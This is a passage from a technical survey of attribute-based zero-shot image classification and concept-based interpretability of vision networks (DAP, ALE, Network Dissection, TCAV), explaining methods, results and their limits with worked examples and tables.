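| Animals, classes recognised | 41.0% | 48.5% |
| Animals, mean attribute AUC | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Birds, classes recognised | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| Birds, mean attribute AUC | 0.648 | 0.594 |

The results come from *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*. The bird collection has 312 attributes and 200 species, with 50 of the species reserved for the test. Part of ALE's advantage comes from better use of the descriptions. Each entry in the animal table starts as an average of ten students' votes, which DAP has to reduce to yes or no but ALE can use as it is. When Akata and colleagues gave ALE yes-or-no entries coded as +1 and −1, its accuracy on animals fell to 41.8%, almost the same as DAP's, while on birds it still reached 19.6%.

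ALE still has a number for each attribute. Multiplying θ(x)ᵀ by W gives a list of scores sᵢ(x), and the match is their weighted sum:

F(x, y) = Σ sᵢ(x) · φᵢ(y)

A user can see how much "stripes" contributed to the choice of zebra over horse, which was impossible with the final classifier in Kumar's face program. But training doesn't require the "stripes" score to be high when an image shows stripes. With 40 known animals, training constrains at most 40 weighted sums of the 85 scores. Many different sets of scores produce the same sums, so another score can make up for a wrong "paws" score.

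The figures for birds suggest that this matters in practice. ALE recognised more than twice as many birds as DAP, but its attribute scores were worse at detecting the named attributes. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ALE's margin over guessing was more than a third smaller than DAP's. Akata and colleagues concluded that their attribute scores should still be interpretable, especially for animals, where ALE's average AUC is the same as DAP's. However, ALE's AUC was above 0.9 for some animal attributes and below 0.5 for others, and an explanation that cites an attribute with an AUC below 0.5 would mislead more often than inform.

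### Test classes that were not unseen

By 2017 researchers had proposed many more methods and tested them in different ways. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) retested 13 of them under the same conditions, using features from ResNet-101, a deep network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet picture collection. With these features, DAP reached 57.1% on the original ten test animals, up from 41.4% with hand-designed features.

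Most of the gain was doubtful, because six of the ten supposedly unseen animals, including the chimpanzee, the leopard and the giant panda, were among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The network that supplied the features had trained on labelled pictures of them, although the attribute classifiers had not. Xian and colleagues noticed that every method did better on such classes, and chose new test animals that were not among the 1,000.

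They also allowed the 40 known animals as answers. The usual test allows only the unseen classes, but outside the laboratory the program would not be told that a picture shows one of them.

| Method | Original test animals | New test animals | New test animals, known classes allowed | Known animals, all classes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 57.1% | 44.1% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| IAP | 48.1% | 35.9% | 2.1% | 78.2% |
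| ALE | 78.6% | 59.9% | 16.8% | 76.1% |

The new animals may be harder to recognise, so the flaw may not explain the whole drop between the first two columns. The birds are a useful comparison because only one of their 50 test species was in ImageNet's 1,000 classes. DAP's accuracy on birds rose from 37.5% to 40.0% with the new test species.

DAP's 0.0% is more damaging because the program almost never picked an unseen animal over a known one, even though it could tell unseen animals apart when they were the only options. Xian and colleagues explain that known classes act as distractors. Multiplying the detectors' outputs, as DAP does, probably makes this worse. The detectors learned only from known animals, so their outputs tend to fit known signatures, and small advantages multiply. If a known animal fits 10% better on each of 85 attributes, its score is about 3,300 times as high. ALE,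 which adds its scores instead, did better on unseen animals but still got more than four in five of them wrong.

This result also means that a correct answer in the easier test is limited evidence that the detectors measure the attributes they are named after. A "spots" detector that mainly measures similarity to known animals may still rank ten new animals fairly well. The program has to distinguish a new animal from the known ones only when the known ones are also possible answers.

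### What a description leaves open

Even perfect detectors would not solve the problem completely, because a table of classes and attributes doesn't show which attributes occur together. Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, calculated how much error this missing information can cause. They drop DAP's assumption that all members of a class have the same attributes, so each entry in their table is the share of a class's members that have the attribute.

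In their example, there are two equally common classes and two attributes, and every entry in the table is one half. The table alone can't show which of two cases holds. Members of the first class could have both attributes or neither, while members of the second have exactly one, so that counting attributes identifies the class of every item. Or members of both classes could have both attributes or neither, equally often, in which case no rule can do better than chance.

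For a given distribution p of attributes and classes, with equally common classes, the best possible rule assigns each combination of attributes v to the class j in which it is most frequent. Its error is

Q(p) = 1 − Σ maxⱼ p(v, j)

where the sum runs over all combinations v. Mazzetto and colleagues define Q as the largest value of Q(p) among all distributions that agree with the table. No method that has only the table can guarantee an error below Q. They also prove that the bound is tight: some rule, which may choose at random between classes, has an expected error of at most Q whichever of those distributions is the true one.

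Adding an attribute does not lower the bound if it could be a copy of one already used. Suppose that 90% of one class and 20% of another have an attribute. Assigning items by that attribute alone gives an error of 15%. If a second attribute has the same percentages and is independent of the first within each class, using both lowers the error to 11.5%. If the second is an exact copy of the first, the error stays at 15%. The table is consistent with both cases, so Q is 15%. DAP in effect assumes independence, so it becomes more confident even when the second attribute adds no information.

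Finding Q is a linear programming problem, which computers solve routinely, but it needs a variable for every class and every combination of attributes. With 85 attributes there are about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations, so Q can be calculated exactly in this form only for much shorter lists of attributes. In experiments on standard collections, Mazzetto and colleagues found that their analysis could help predict which classes existing methods would confuse.

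The bound leaves out errors that arise when detectors trained on known classes fail on unseen ones. Without further assumptions, those errors have no useful limit. Mazzetto and colleagues cite a proof by Romera-Paredes and Torr that the error can be arbitrarily large if the attribute rows of the known classes are all at right angles to those of the unseen classes. In that case, the known classes provide no information about the attributes that matter.

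### From attributes to words

Tables of attributes take a lot of work to make, and nobody has made one for all of ImageNet's roughly 21,000 classes. Label embedding can work without one, because φ(y) can be any list of numbers that describes a class. Akata and colleagues tried lists learned from how words occur together in Wikipedia. Accuracy on animals was 32.5% with these lists and 48.5% with attributes. *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2014) reports more encouraging results with descriptions learned from text. The positions in such a list have no names, so a user can no longer look up a score for "stripes". Xian and colleagues tested nine methods with Wikipedia lists on some 20,000 unseen ImageNet classes, and none reached 1% accuracy.

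Image-text models made this approach practical by learning from captions. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, trained on 400 million captioned pictures. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training brings the lists for matching pairs close together. To recognise a zebra, the program compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a zebra" and "a photo of a horse" and picks the closest. "Zero-shot" now means something weaker than it did in 2009, because although the user supplies no training pictures, CLIP has very probably processed many pictures of zebras with the word "zebra" beside them. Xian and colleagues had tried to remove a similar overlap between training and test classes.

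Such a model can also be given descriptions of each class, but their content may contribute little to its accuracy. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022), Menon and Vondrick had a language model list the visible features of each class, added each feature to the class name, as in "a tiger, which has stripes", and averaged the resulting scores. Accuracy improved, and the features seemed to explain the answers. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), Roth and colleagues replaced the features with random words and characters and obtained similar gains. Much of the benefit apparently came from averaging over many versions of the class name.

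In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2025), Ma and colleagues used a test designed to exclude this averaging effect. They selected descriptions that distinguish a class from the classes CLIP is most likely to confuse it with, and these improved accuracy on seven image datasets. The content of a description can therefore help, but a higher score after adding "which has stripes" doesn't show that the model used stripes to classify the image, because CLIP can identify a zebra from the class name alone. DAP could not identify a zebra without its "stripes" number, although that number could be wrong about stripes.

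## Attribute classifiers that learn a correlated property instead

DAP needs attribute detectors that still work on unfamiliar classes, where properties occur in new combinations. In the year DAP appeared, Farhadi and colleagues warned that ordinary training often fails to produce such detectors. Their example was a "wheel" classifier that, like the "wheel" axis described earlier, learns to detect metal instead of wheels when trained on pictures of cars, motorbikes, buses and trains.

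### Sixty-four named attributes and a thousand unnamed ones

To study the problem, Farhadi and colleagues needed attribute labels for each object, not just for each class. They took about 12,000 objects in 20 classes from PASCAL VOC 2008, a standard photo collection, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to label them with 64 attributes. The attributes covered shapes ("3D boxy"), parts ("has wheel") and materials ("furry"). Workers agreed with each other on 84.1% of labels, about as often as the researchers did among themselves.

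The team then used Yahoo's image search to collect pictures of 12 other classes, including wolves, carriages, jet skis and centaurs. They chose classes that resemble the PASCAL ones but combine attributes differently. A centaur, for instance, has a person's torso and a horse's legs. A wheel detector that learned to recognize wheels from the PASCAL pictures should still work on the Yahoo pictures, while one that learned to recognize metal instead should do worse.

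The 64 attributes were too few to tell all the classes apart. Even when a simple classifier received the true attribute labels, it separated the PASCAL classes with only 74% accuracy, partly because a cat and a dog can have the same labels. Farhadi and colleagues therefore added 1,000 unnamed "discriminative attributes". To make each one, a program randomly picked one to five classes or attributes for each side of a comparison, such as cats on one side and dogs on the other, and ignored all other objects. It also picked a type of feature, such as texture, and trained a linear SVM to separate the two sides. From tens of thousands of these comparisons, the program kept those it could predict well on validation pictures.

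The program recognised classes about as well with the unnamed attributes alone as with both kinds. It still needed the named attributes to describe unfamiliar objects and to recognise classes from descriptions.

### Selecting features one class at a time

Farhadi and colleagues tried to keep metal out of the "wheel" classifier by restricting which of the 9,751 image features it could use. Their procedure has four steps:

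1. Train a classifier on cars alone, to separate cars with visible wheels from cars without. Both groups are metallic, so features that detect metal are of little use.
2. Keep only the features that this classifier uses. Its training includes a penalty on the size of every weight, which leaves most weights at exactly zero.
3. Do the same for motorbikes, buses and trains, and pool all the features kept.
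4. Train a single "wheel" classifier on objects of all classes, using only the pooled features.

They trained classifiers on the PASCAL pictures with and without this selection, and then measured how closely "wheel" and "metallic" went together:

| Labels or predictions | Correlation of "wheel" and "metallic" |
|---|---|
| True labels, PASCAL | 0.71 |
| True labels, Yahoo | 0.17 |
| Predictions on Yahoo, all features | 0.56 |
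| Predictions on Yahoo, selected features | 0.28 |

Classifiers trained on all the features reproduced much of the PASCAL correlation on pictures where it no longer held. Feature selection removed nearly three quarters of the excess correlation. Some may have remained because the last step trains on all classes together, so the classifier can rely on metal again if any selected feature carries information about it.

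A lower correlation alone would be weak evidence, because detectors that made more random errors would also correlate less. But selection also improved results on tasks that require correct names. Accuracy in recognising the Yahoo classes from descriptions alone rose from 25.2% to 32.5%. The program also reported when an object lacked an attribute typical of its class, such as an aeroplane with no visible wing, and the share of these reports that were correct rose from 54.8% to 68.2%. For reports of unexpected attributes, such as skin on a dining table, the share rose from 24.5% to 47.3%, so more than half were still wrong. In one of these errors, the program reported horns on a road bike, probably because of the handlebars.

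The procedure requires about 768,000 judgments (64 labels for each of 12,000 objects), compared with 4,250 for the whole animal table that Lampert and colleagues used. It cannot use that table, because every tiger has the same labels and there are no tigers "without paws" to compare. Even with labels for each object, a class may contain few objects that have an attribute or few that lack it, and a chance correlation among those few can lead the procedure to select the wrong features. Some correlations also hold within a class. For example, if most cars with visible wheels were photographed from the side, the procedure would select features that detect a side view.

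### Penalties for sharing features

Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, proposed a method that does not need labels for each object. They start from a set of pictures in which the furry animals are also brown, have ears and live on land. A classifier trained on these pictures to recognize furriness could learn any of the other properties instead. They argue that this risk is greater for attributes than for objects, because one patch of a picture usually belongs to one object but can be brown, round and shiny at once.

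Their method uses what people know about the attributes' meanings. "Brown" and "red" are both colours, so their classifiers should use some of the same features. "Brown" and "furry" should mostly use different ones, however often they occur together. The researchers therefore sort the attributes into groups, such as colours, textures and shapes, and train all the classifiers at once. Let w(d, m) be the weight that the classifier for attribute m gives to feature d. The program looks for weights that minimise

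L(W) + λ · R(W)

where L(W) measures the classifiers' errors on the training pictures, R(W) is a penalty on the weights, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three penalties:

- Lasso: R = Σ_d Σ_m |w(d, m)|
- All-sharing: R = Σ_d √( Σ_m w(d, m)² )
- Grouped (their proposal): R = Σ_d Σ_l √( Σ_{m in group l} w(d, m)² )

If all attributes form one group, the grouped penalty becomes the all-sharing penalty. If every attribute has a group to itself, it becomes the lasso. Suppose two classifiers each need one feature, with a weight of 1. The penalties are then:

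| Penalty | Both use the same feature | Each uses a different feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 2 | 2 |
| All-sharing | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 |
| Grouped, attributes in the same group | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 |
| Grouped, attributes in different groups | 2 | 2 |

The grouped penalty thus favours sharing a feature, but only among related attributes. The formula adds no extra penalty when two groups use the same feature, although Jayaraman and colleagues describe unrelated attributes as competing for features. Both L and R are sums of separate terms for each group. For a given λ, the program would therefore learn the same "brown" classifier even if the researchers deleted every texture attribute. The other colours in its group draw "brown" away from texture. A feature that also helps to detect red and yellow adds less to the penalty than one that only "brown" would use, and such shared features usually measure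 colour.

### Results on birds, animals and objects

Jayaraman and colleagues tested the penalties on three collections: the birds that Akata and colleagues had used, with the attributes in 28 groups; Animals with Attributes, with nine groups; and 25 of Farhadi and colleagues' attributes, in three groups. They compared classifiers trained with the penalties to ordinary classifiers, each trained separately, and to the class-by-class selection of 2009.

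They measured detection by average precision. A program ranks the pictures by score. At each picture that has the attribute, it calculates the share of pictures ranked so far that have it, and then it averages those shares. A perfect detector gets 100. Random ranking gives roughly the percentage of pictures that have the attribute, so figures are comparable only within a column. The last three columns show how often DAP recognised unseen classes with each set of detectors.

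| Method | Detection, birds | Detection, animals | Detection, objects | DAP, birds | DAP, animals | DAP, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.4 | 53.7 | 27.3 | 9.7% | 26.3% | 20.1% |
| Class by class | 19.1 | – | 27.3 | 9.1% | – | 20.0% |
| Lasso | 17.8 | 52.7 | 27.1 | 7.3% | 25.3% | 9.9% |
| All-sharing | 17.8 | 53.8 | 26.0 | 7.3% | 19.4% | 7.0% |
| Grouped | 21.1 | 55.0 | 29.9 | 10.7% | 30.6% | 19.4% |

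The grouped penalty gave the best detectors for unseen classes in all three collections, though the gains were modest. In the object collection, better detectors did not improve recognition. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute this to DAP being less reliable with only 25 attributes.

Classifiers can detect attributes better and still rely on correlated properties. A more telling test compares results on all new pictures of known classes with results on the exceptions among them, such as albino elephants, which are not grey. On objects, average precision for all such pictures fell from 37.7 with ordinary classifiers to 30.2 with the grouped penalty, but for the exceptions it rose from 28.5 to 33.2. This pattern would be expected if the ordinary classifiers had relied on the usual combinations of properties. On birds, the grouped penalty did better on both sets, so the gain may simply reflect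 better classifiers.

Jayaraman and colleagues also examined where in the picture the evidence for an attribute came from. For birds, the program had computed each feature from a known body part, so they could add up how much each part p contributed to a score:

l(p) = Σ |x(i) · w(i)|

Here x(i) is the value of feature i, w(i) is its weight, and the sum runs over the features from part p. For one bird with a brown wing, the ordinary "brown wing" classifier relied mostly on the head, while the grouped one relied almost entirely on the wing. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no score for how often each method picked the right part. Because the formula uses absolute values, it mixes evidence for the attribute with evidence against it. Many of the attribute groups for birds are defined by a body part, such as all the wing colours, so the grouping indirectly gives the program information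 about where to look.

Using groups instead of labels for each object requires much less human judgment. The bird dataset came with groups, but the researchers sorted the attributes for the object dataset themselves. A wrong grouping would encourage sharing between the wrong attributes, and even a sensible one does nothing to separate correlated attributes within a group. Neither method helps when one word covers several appearances. In *Divide, Share, and Conquer*, a later book chapter, Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues point out that a fluffy dog and a fluffy towel do not look alike, although a single "fluffy" classifier has to recognise both.

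The gains may not carry over to features from deep networks. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, applied the 2014 method to features from ResNet-50 and tested the 20 animal attributes that depended most on another attribute being present. When the other attribute was absent, average precision fell from 19.4 to 18.4. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, repeated the experiment and found a rise from 19.5 to 20.6. When the other attribute was present, average precision fell by 2.0 points in the original and rose by 0.8 in the repeat. The effect is evidently small, and its direction is uncertain.

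### Why accuracy cannot settle what a classifier learned

Suppose that properties A and B, such as wheels and metal, always occur together in a collection of pictures. The labels for A and B are then identical, and any classifier f is exactly as accurate at detecting one as the other. If the two properties occasionally come apart, the accuracies can differ, but only by a limited amount:

| P(f = A) − P(f = B) | ≤ P(A ≠ B)

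A detector's accuracy on wheels and its accuracy on metal compare the same predictions with two lists of labels, so they can differ only because of pictures where the labels differ. In the street scenes described earlier, six pictures out of a hundred had wheels without metal or metal without wheels, so a perfect metal detector is at least 94% accurate as a wheel detector. Testing on more pictures of the same kind does not change this, even if none of them were used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use.

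When several properties predict a class equally well, networks rely on some more than others. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the class perfectly. They then tested the networks on every combination, such as the colour of class 1 with the shape of class 2. All three types of network relied mostly on colour, two of them almost exclusively. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender or age. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that networks tend to use properties with simple descriptions, because many more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complicated ones.

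Classifiers trained on modern image features can still make this mistake. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew handwritten digits in ten textures and trained linear classifiers on ten fixed sets of image features, including those of DINOv2 and a version of CLIP. When each digit always had the same texture in training, average accuracy was 98.7% on similar pictures and 0.5% on pictures whose texture belonged to another digit. When texture was unrelated to the digit in training, accuracy on these conflicting pictures was 58.9%, so the features contained usable information about shape. When a quarter of the training pictures broke the pattern, accuracy on conflicting pictures was still only 38.3%.

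Natural photographs contain similar correlations without anyone adding them. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers for 148 kinds of object on ResNet-50 features. For each kind, they then trained a second classifier, using pictures the first had wrongly accepted as the positive examples, so the second "horse" classifier was trained without any pictures of horses. On average, the second classifiers still detected the named object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first ones and 50% for guessing.

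Pictures in which the correlated properties don't occur together, like those of the Yahoo classes, can expose the mistake, but a tester can only separate properties that someone has labeled. In the face experiment of Scimeca and colleagues, the networks were 100% accurate on pictures in which ethnicity, gender and age all indicated the same answer, yet none of the three fully explained the networks' answers. The researchers suspect that the networks also used a property that the collection did not label.

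## Looking for named concepts in networks already trained

The attribute detectors described so far were each built for a concept named in advance. After deep networks overtook hand-designed features, some researchers instead took a network trained for another task and searched it for numbers that already corresponded to a concept people could name.

### Objects in a network trained on scenes

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a network that had learned from 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Its training labels named only scenes, not objects. To test whether objects mattered to its answers, the researchers deleted labelled regions from a picture one at a time, always choosing the region whose removal least reduced the network's score for the correct scene, until the network got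 the scene wrong. In bedroom pictures, the bed was among the last things left 87% of the time, compared with 28% for walls and 21% for windows.

They then looked at single units. A unit is one axis of a layer or, in a convolutional layer, one channel with its whole feature map. For each unit, Mechanical Turk workers saw the 60 picture regions that produced the highest values, wrote down what the regions had in common and marked the ones that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their regions. Of the 256 units in the last layer with feature maps, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different kind. Another 115 did not detect any object.

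The network seems to have developed detectors for objects that helped with its task. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a large set of scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most useful clue.

Face networks gave a similar result. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, trained a network called DeepID2+ on about 290,000 pictures of 12,000 people, using only identities as labels. For each attribute, they then looked for the single unit, out of 512 in the top layer, that best separated faces with the attribute from faces without it. For some attributes, one unit was right about 97% of the time on people the network had not seen in training. Kumar and colleagues had used attributes to recognise people, and Sun and colleagues describe their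 work as the inverse. The 97% figure measures only how well a unit detects an attribute, and a unit that separates men from women this well may also respond to beards or short hair.

### Network Dissection

Asking people to name units is slow, and the 60 strongest responses reveal little about how a unit behaves on other pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a measurement. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact region that shows the concept. The method then has five steps:

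1. Run every picture through the network and record the feature map of each unit k.
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of the unit's values exceed, counting all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the picture and mark the points above the threshold. The marked region is the unit's mask, Mₖ(x).
4. Compare the mask with L_c(x), the region labelled with concept c, by dividing the area they share by the area that at least one of them covers. This is the intersection over union:

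IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The sums in step 4 run over all pictures with labels of the relevant kind, so a unit cannot score well on a few striking examples alone. Bau and colleagues grade a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts detected by at least one unit, so six units that detect lamps add only one to the count.

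An IoU threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a unit's masks cover 500 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 1,500, and they share 100. The IoU is 100 / 1,900, or about 0.053, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 80% of its mask area lies outside the lamps and it misses 93% of the lamp area.

For units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters judged 71% of the automatic names to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. The training task also affected which units appeared. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, since its input had no colours.

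### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues used this count to test whether a network's own axes are special. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene network and applied a random rotation Q to them. If f(x) is the layer's original output, the rotated output is

r = Q f(x)

Each new axis is a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so no information is lost, and the reverse rotation Qᵀ recovers the original values. If g stands for the later layers, the network

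g′(r) = g(Qᵀ r)

gives exactly the same answers as before.

If a layer has two units, one for lamps and one for beds, rotating its axes by 45 degrees gives the new axes A = (lamp + bed) / √2 and B = (bed − lamp) / √2, and neither can be named for lamps or beds alone.

| Picture | Lamp unit | Bed unit | New axis A | New axis B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Bed only | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
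| Both | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Axis A has the same value for a picture with only a lamp as for one with only a bed, and axis B has the same value for a picture with both as for one with neither. But (A − B) / √2 is the lamp value, which a later layer can easily compute.

Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes to test whether training places nameable concepts on them in particular or whether such concepts lie along most directions. If concepts lay along most directions, the rotation would change which concepts the axes match but not how many. The number of matches fell by 80%, as expected if training places concepts on the axes. They also tried partial rotations, and the further they turned the axes, the fewer concepts matched.

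In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of matched concepts dropped in both. To check whether later layers could learn from rotated axes without being given the reverse rotation, they also retrained the top layers of a network that had started at 50.3% accuracy. It reached 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. Two networks can therefore be about equally accurate and differ greatly in how many of their axes have names.

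These results conflict with the earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random directions look as meaningful as single units. They looked only at the few pictures with the highest values, whereas the IoU covers the whole collection. Top pictures can make a direction seem to match a concept better than it does. For example, Zhou and colleagues found a rotated axis whose top pictures consistently showed heads, but its IoU for heads was lower than that of the best original unit.

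The 80% figure depends partly on the cutoff and on Broden's labels. A unit counts only if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so small drops in many scores could remove many concepts at once. A direction that matches a concept Broden doesn't label counts as matching nothing. Even so, the original axes clearly had an advantage over random ones. A likely reason is that the network applies its non-linear function to each unit separately, which makes the axes different from other directions during training.

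Some training methods weaken this advantage. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, left far fewer unique detectors, although accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that it lets the network rotate its axes more freely as it learns. Concept whitening later used this freedom deliberately, choosing a rotation that aligns axes with named concepts.

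### Concepts spread over several units

A random direction is a weak competitor for a single unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best unit for each concept with the best combination they could learn. They kept the thresholds of Network Dissection and predicted a concept's region from all the units in a layer:

M(x; w) = σ( Σ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here Aₖ(x) is the feature map of unit k, the bracket is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Each concept has its own weights w, learned through training. In a second task, Fong and Vedaldi used each unit's average value to predict only whether the concept appeared anywhere in the picture.

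The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit in AlexNet, an early deep network with five convolutional layers.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the region | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting presence | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions come from a shortage of data. In layer 5, the combination did worse on 133 concepts in the second task, and 103 of these had 20 or fewer training pictures. With so few examples, the program can fit 256 weights to chance features of those pictures.

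Accuracy at detecting whether a concept was present stopped improving at around 50 units for most types of concept, though 15 were nearly enough for scenes. Single units also helped detect several concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a sensible category that Broden does not label. The advantage of single units over random directions therefore doesn't rule out that most concepts lie along directions that are not axes.

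The weights also show which concepts the network represents similarly. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights for different concepts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For weights trained to mark the exact region of a wheel, the closest concepts were "bicycle" (0.86) and "motorbike" (0.66). For weights trained only to detect whether a picture contained a wheel, the closest were "headlight" (0.66) and "car" (0.53). A label for the whole picture lets the classifier use anything that tends to appear with wheels, as Farhadi and colleagues had found with metal.

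### Splitting a class into concept directions

Knowing where a concept lies does not explain an answer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, therefore connected concept directions to the network's classes. In many networks the last layer computes the score for class k as wₖ · a + bₖ, where a is the list of values below it. Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers for 660 objects and parts, which gave them a direction q for each, and wrote the class weights as a sum of such directions:

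wₖ = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

The program adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the remainder *r*, and it allows only positive weights *s*. Multiplying both sides of the equation by *a* splits a picture's score into one contribution from each concept and one from *r*.

For one picture that the network labelled "topiary garden", the contributions included "hedge" at 21.0%, "palm" at 7.6%, "tail" at 6.6% and "sheep" at 4.5%, with 46.0% unexplained. The list can show that an answer has a doubtful basis, as when one network's correct answer of "crosswalk" drew on the "airplane" direction. An odd entry can also come from a poorly named direction. The "sheep" direction may respond to any rounded, woolly shape, including a clipped bush.

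The contributions always add up to the network's exact score because r absorbs whatever is left. This would be true even with random directions and invented labels, so it is not evidence that the names are right. The size of r is more informative. For scene recognition with a ResNet-50 network, r averaged 65.9%, so most of what determined the classes lay outside the 660 named directions.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

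Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method that works at any layer and lets users define a concept with their own pictures. In one test, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The method, called TCAV for "testing with concept activation vectors", measures how a concept affects a class, such as stripes and zebras:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record the chosen layer's values for each.
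2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra picture x, calculate how the zebra score h would change if the layer's values f(x) moved slightly along v. This is the directional derivative:

S(x) = lim ( h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ) / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v, as ε approaches 0

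4. Calculate the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

The gradient ∇h lists how strongly the zebra score responds to each axis. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) in a layer with two axes:

| Zebra picture | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
| 3 | (3, 0.5) | 2.2 |
| 4 | (1, −2) | −1.0 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the three positive values were all 0.001, because the score depends on the direction of each effect, not its size.

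Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new set of random pictures each time. They keep a result only if the average score differs significantly, by a t-test, from 0.5, the score expected if the direction has no consistent effect. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the results that passed, "striped" was always the most important of the textures compared.

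Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a setting where they could check independently what a network used. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption such as "cab" on each. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, and tested them on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should fail. For cabs, the networks relied on the image whatever the share of wrong captions, and TCAV gave the image a high score each time. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions, and so did the TCAV score for the image.

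Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, did poorly in the same experiment. Fifty people used them to rate how much the image and the caption mattered to a network. They correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The t-test does not show whether a vector matches its name, since a "wheel" vector that responds to metal can also give consistent and significant scores. A vector can pick up more than the named concept from its example pictures. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were all pinstripes, presumably because the executives in the example pictures wore suits. Chen and colleagues later added an objection based on the geometry of the latent space, which led them to concept whitening.

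### How much the example pictures matter

If a name describes the network, it should stay the same when the example pictures change. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this on one scene network, using ADE20K and Pascal, two parts of Broden, as separate sources of examples. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the source. One unit was labeled a "pool-table" detector with ADE20K and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

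They also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each source and compared the two vectors for each concept:

| Concept | AUC, ADE20K | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Box | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.086 |
| Pole | 0.890 | 0.793 | 0.059 |
| Bag | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.006 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |

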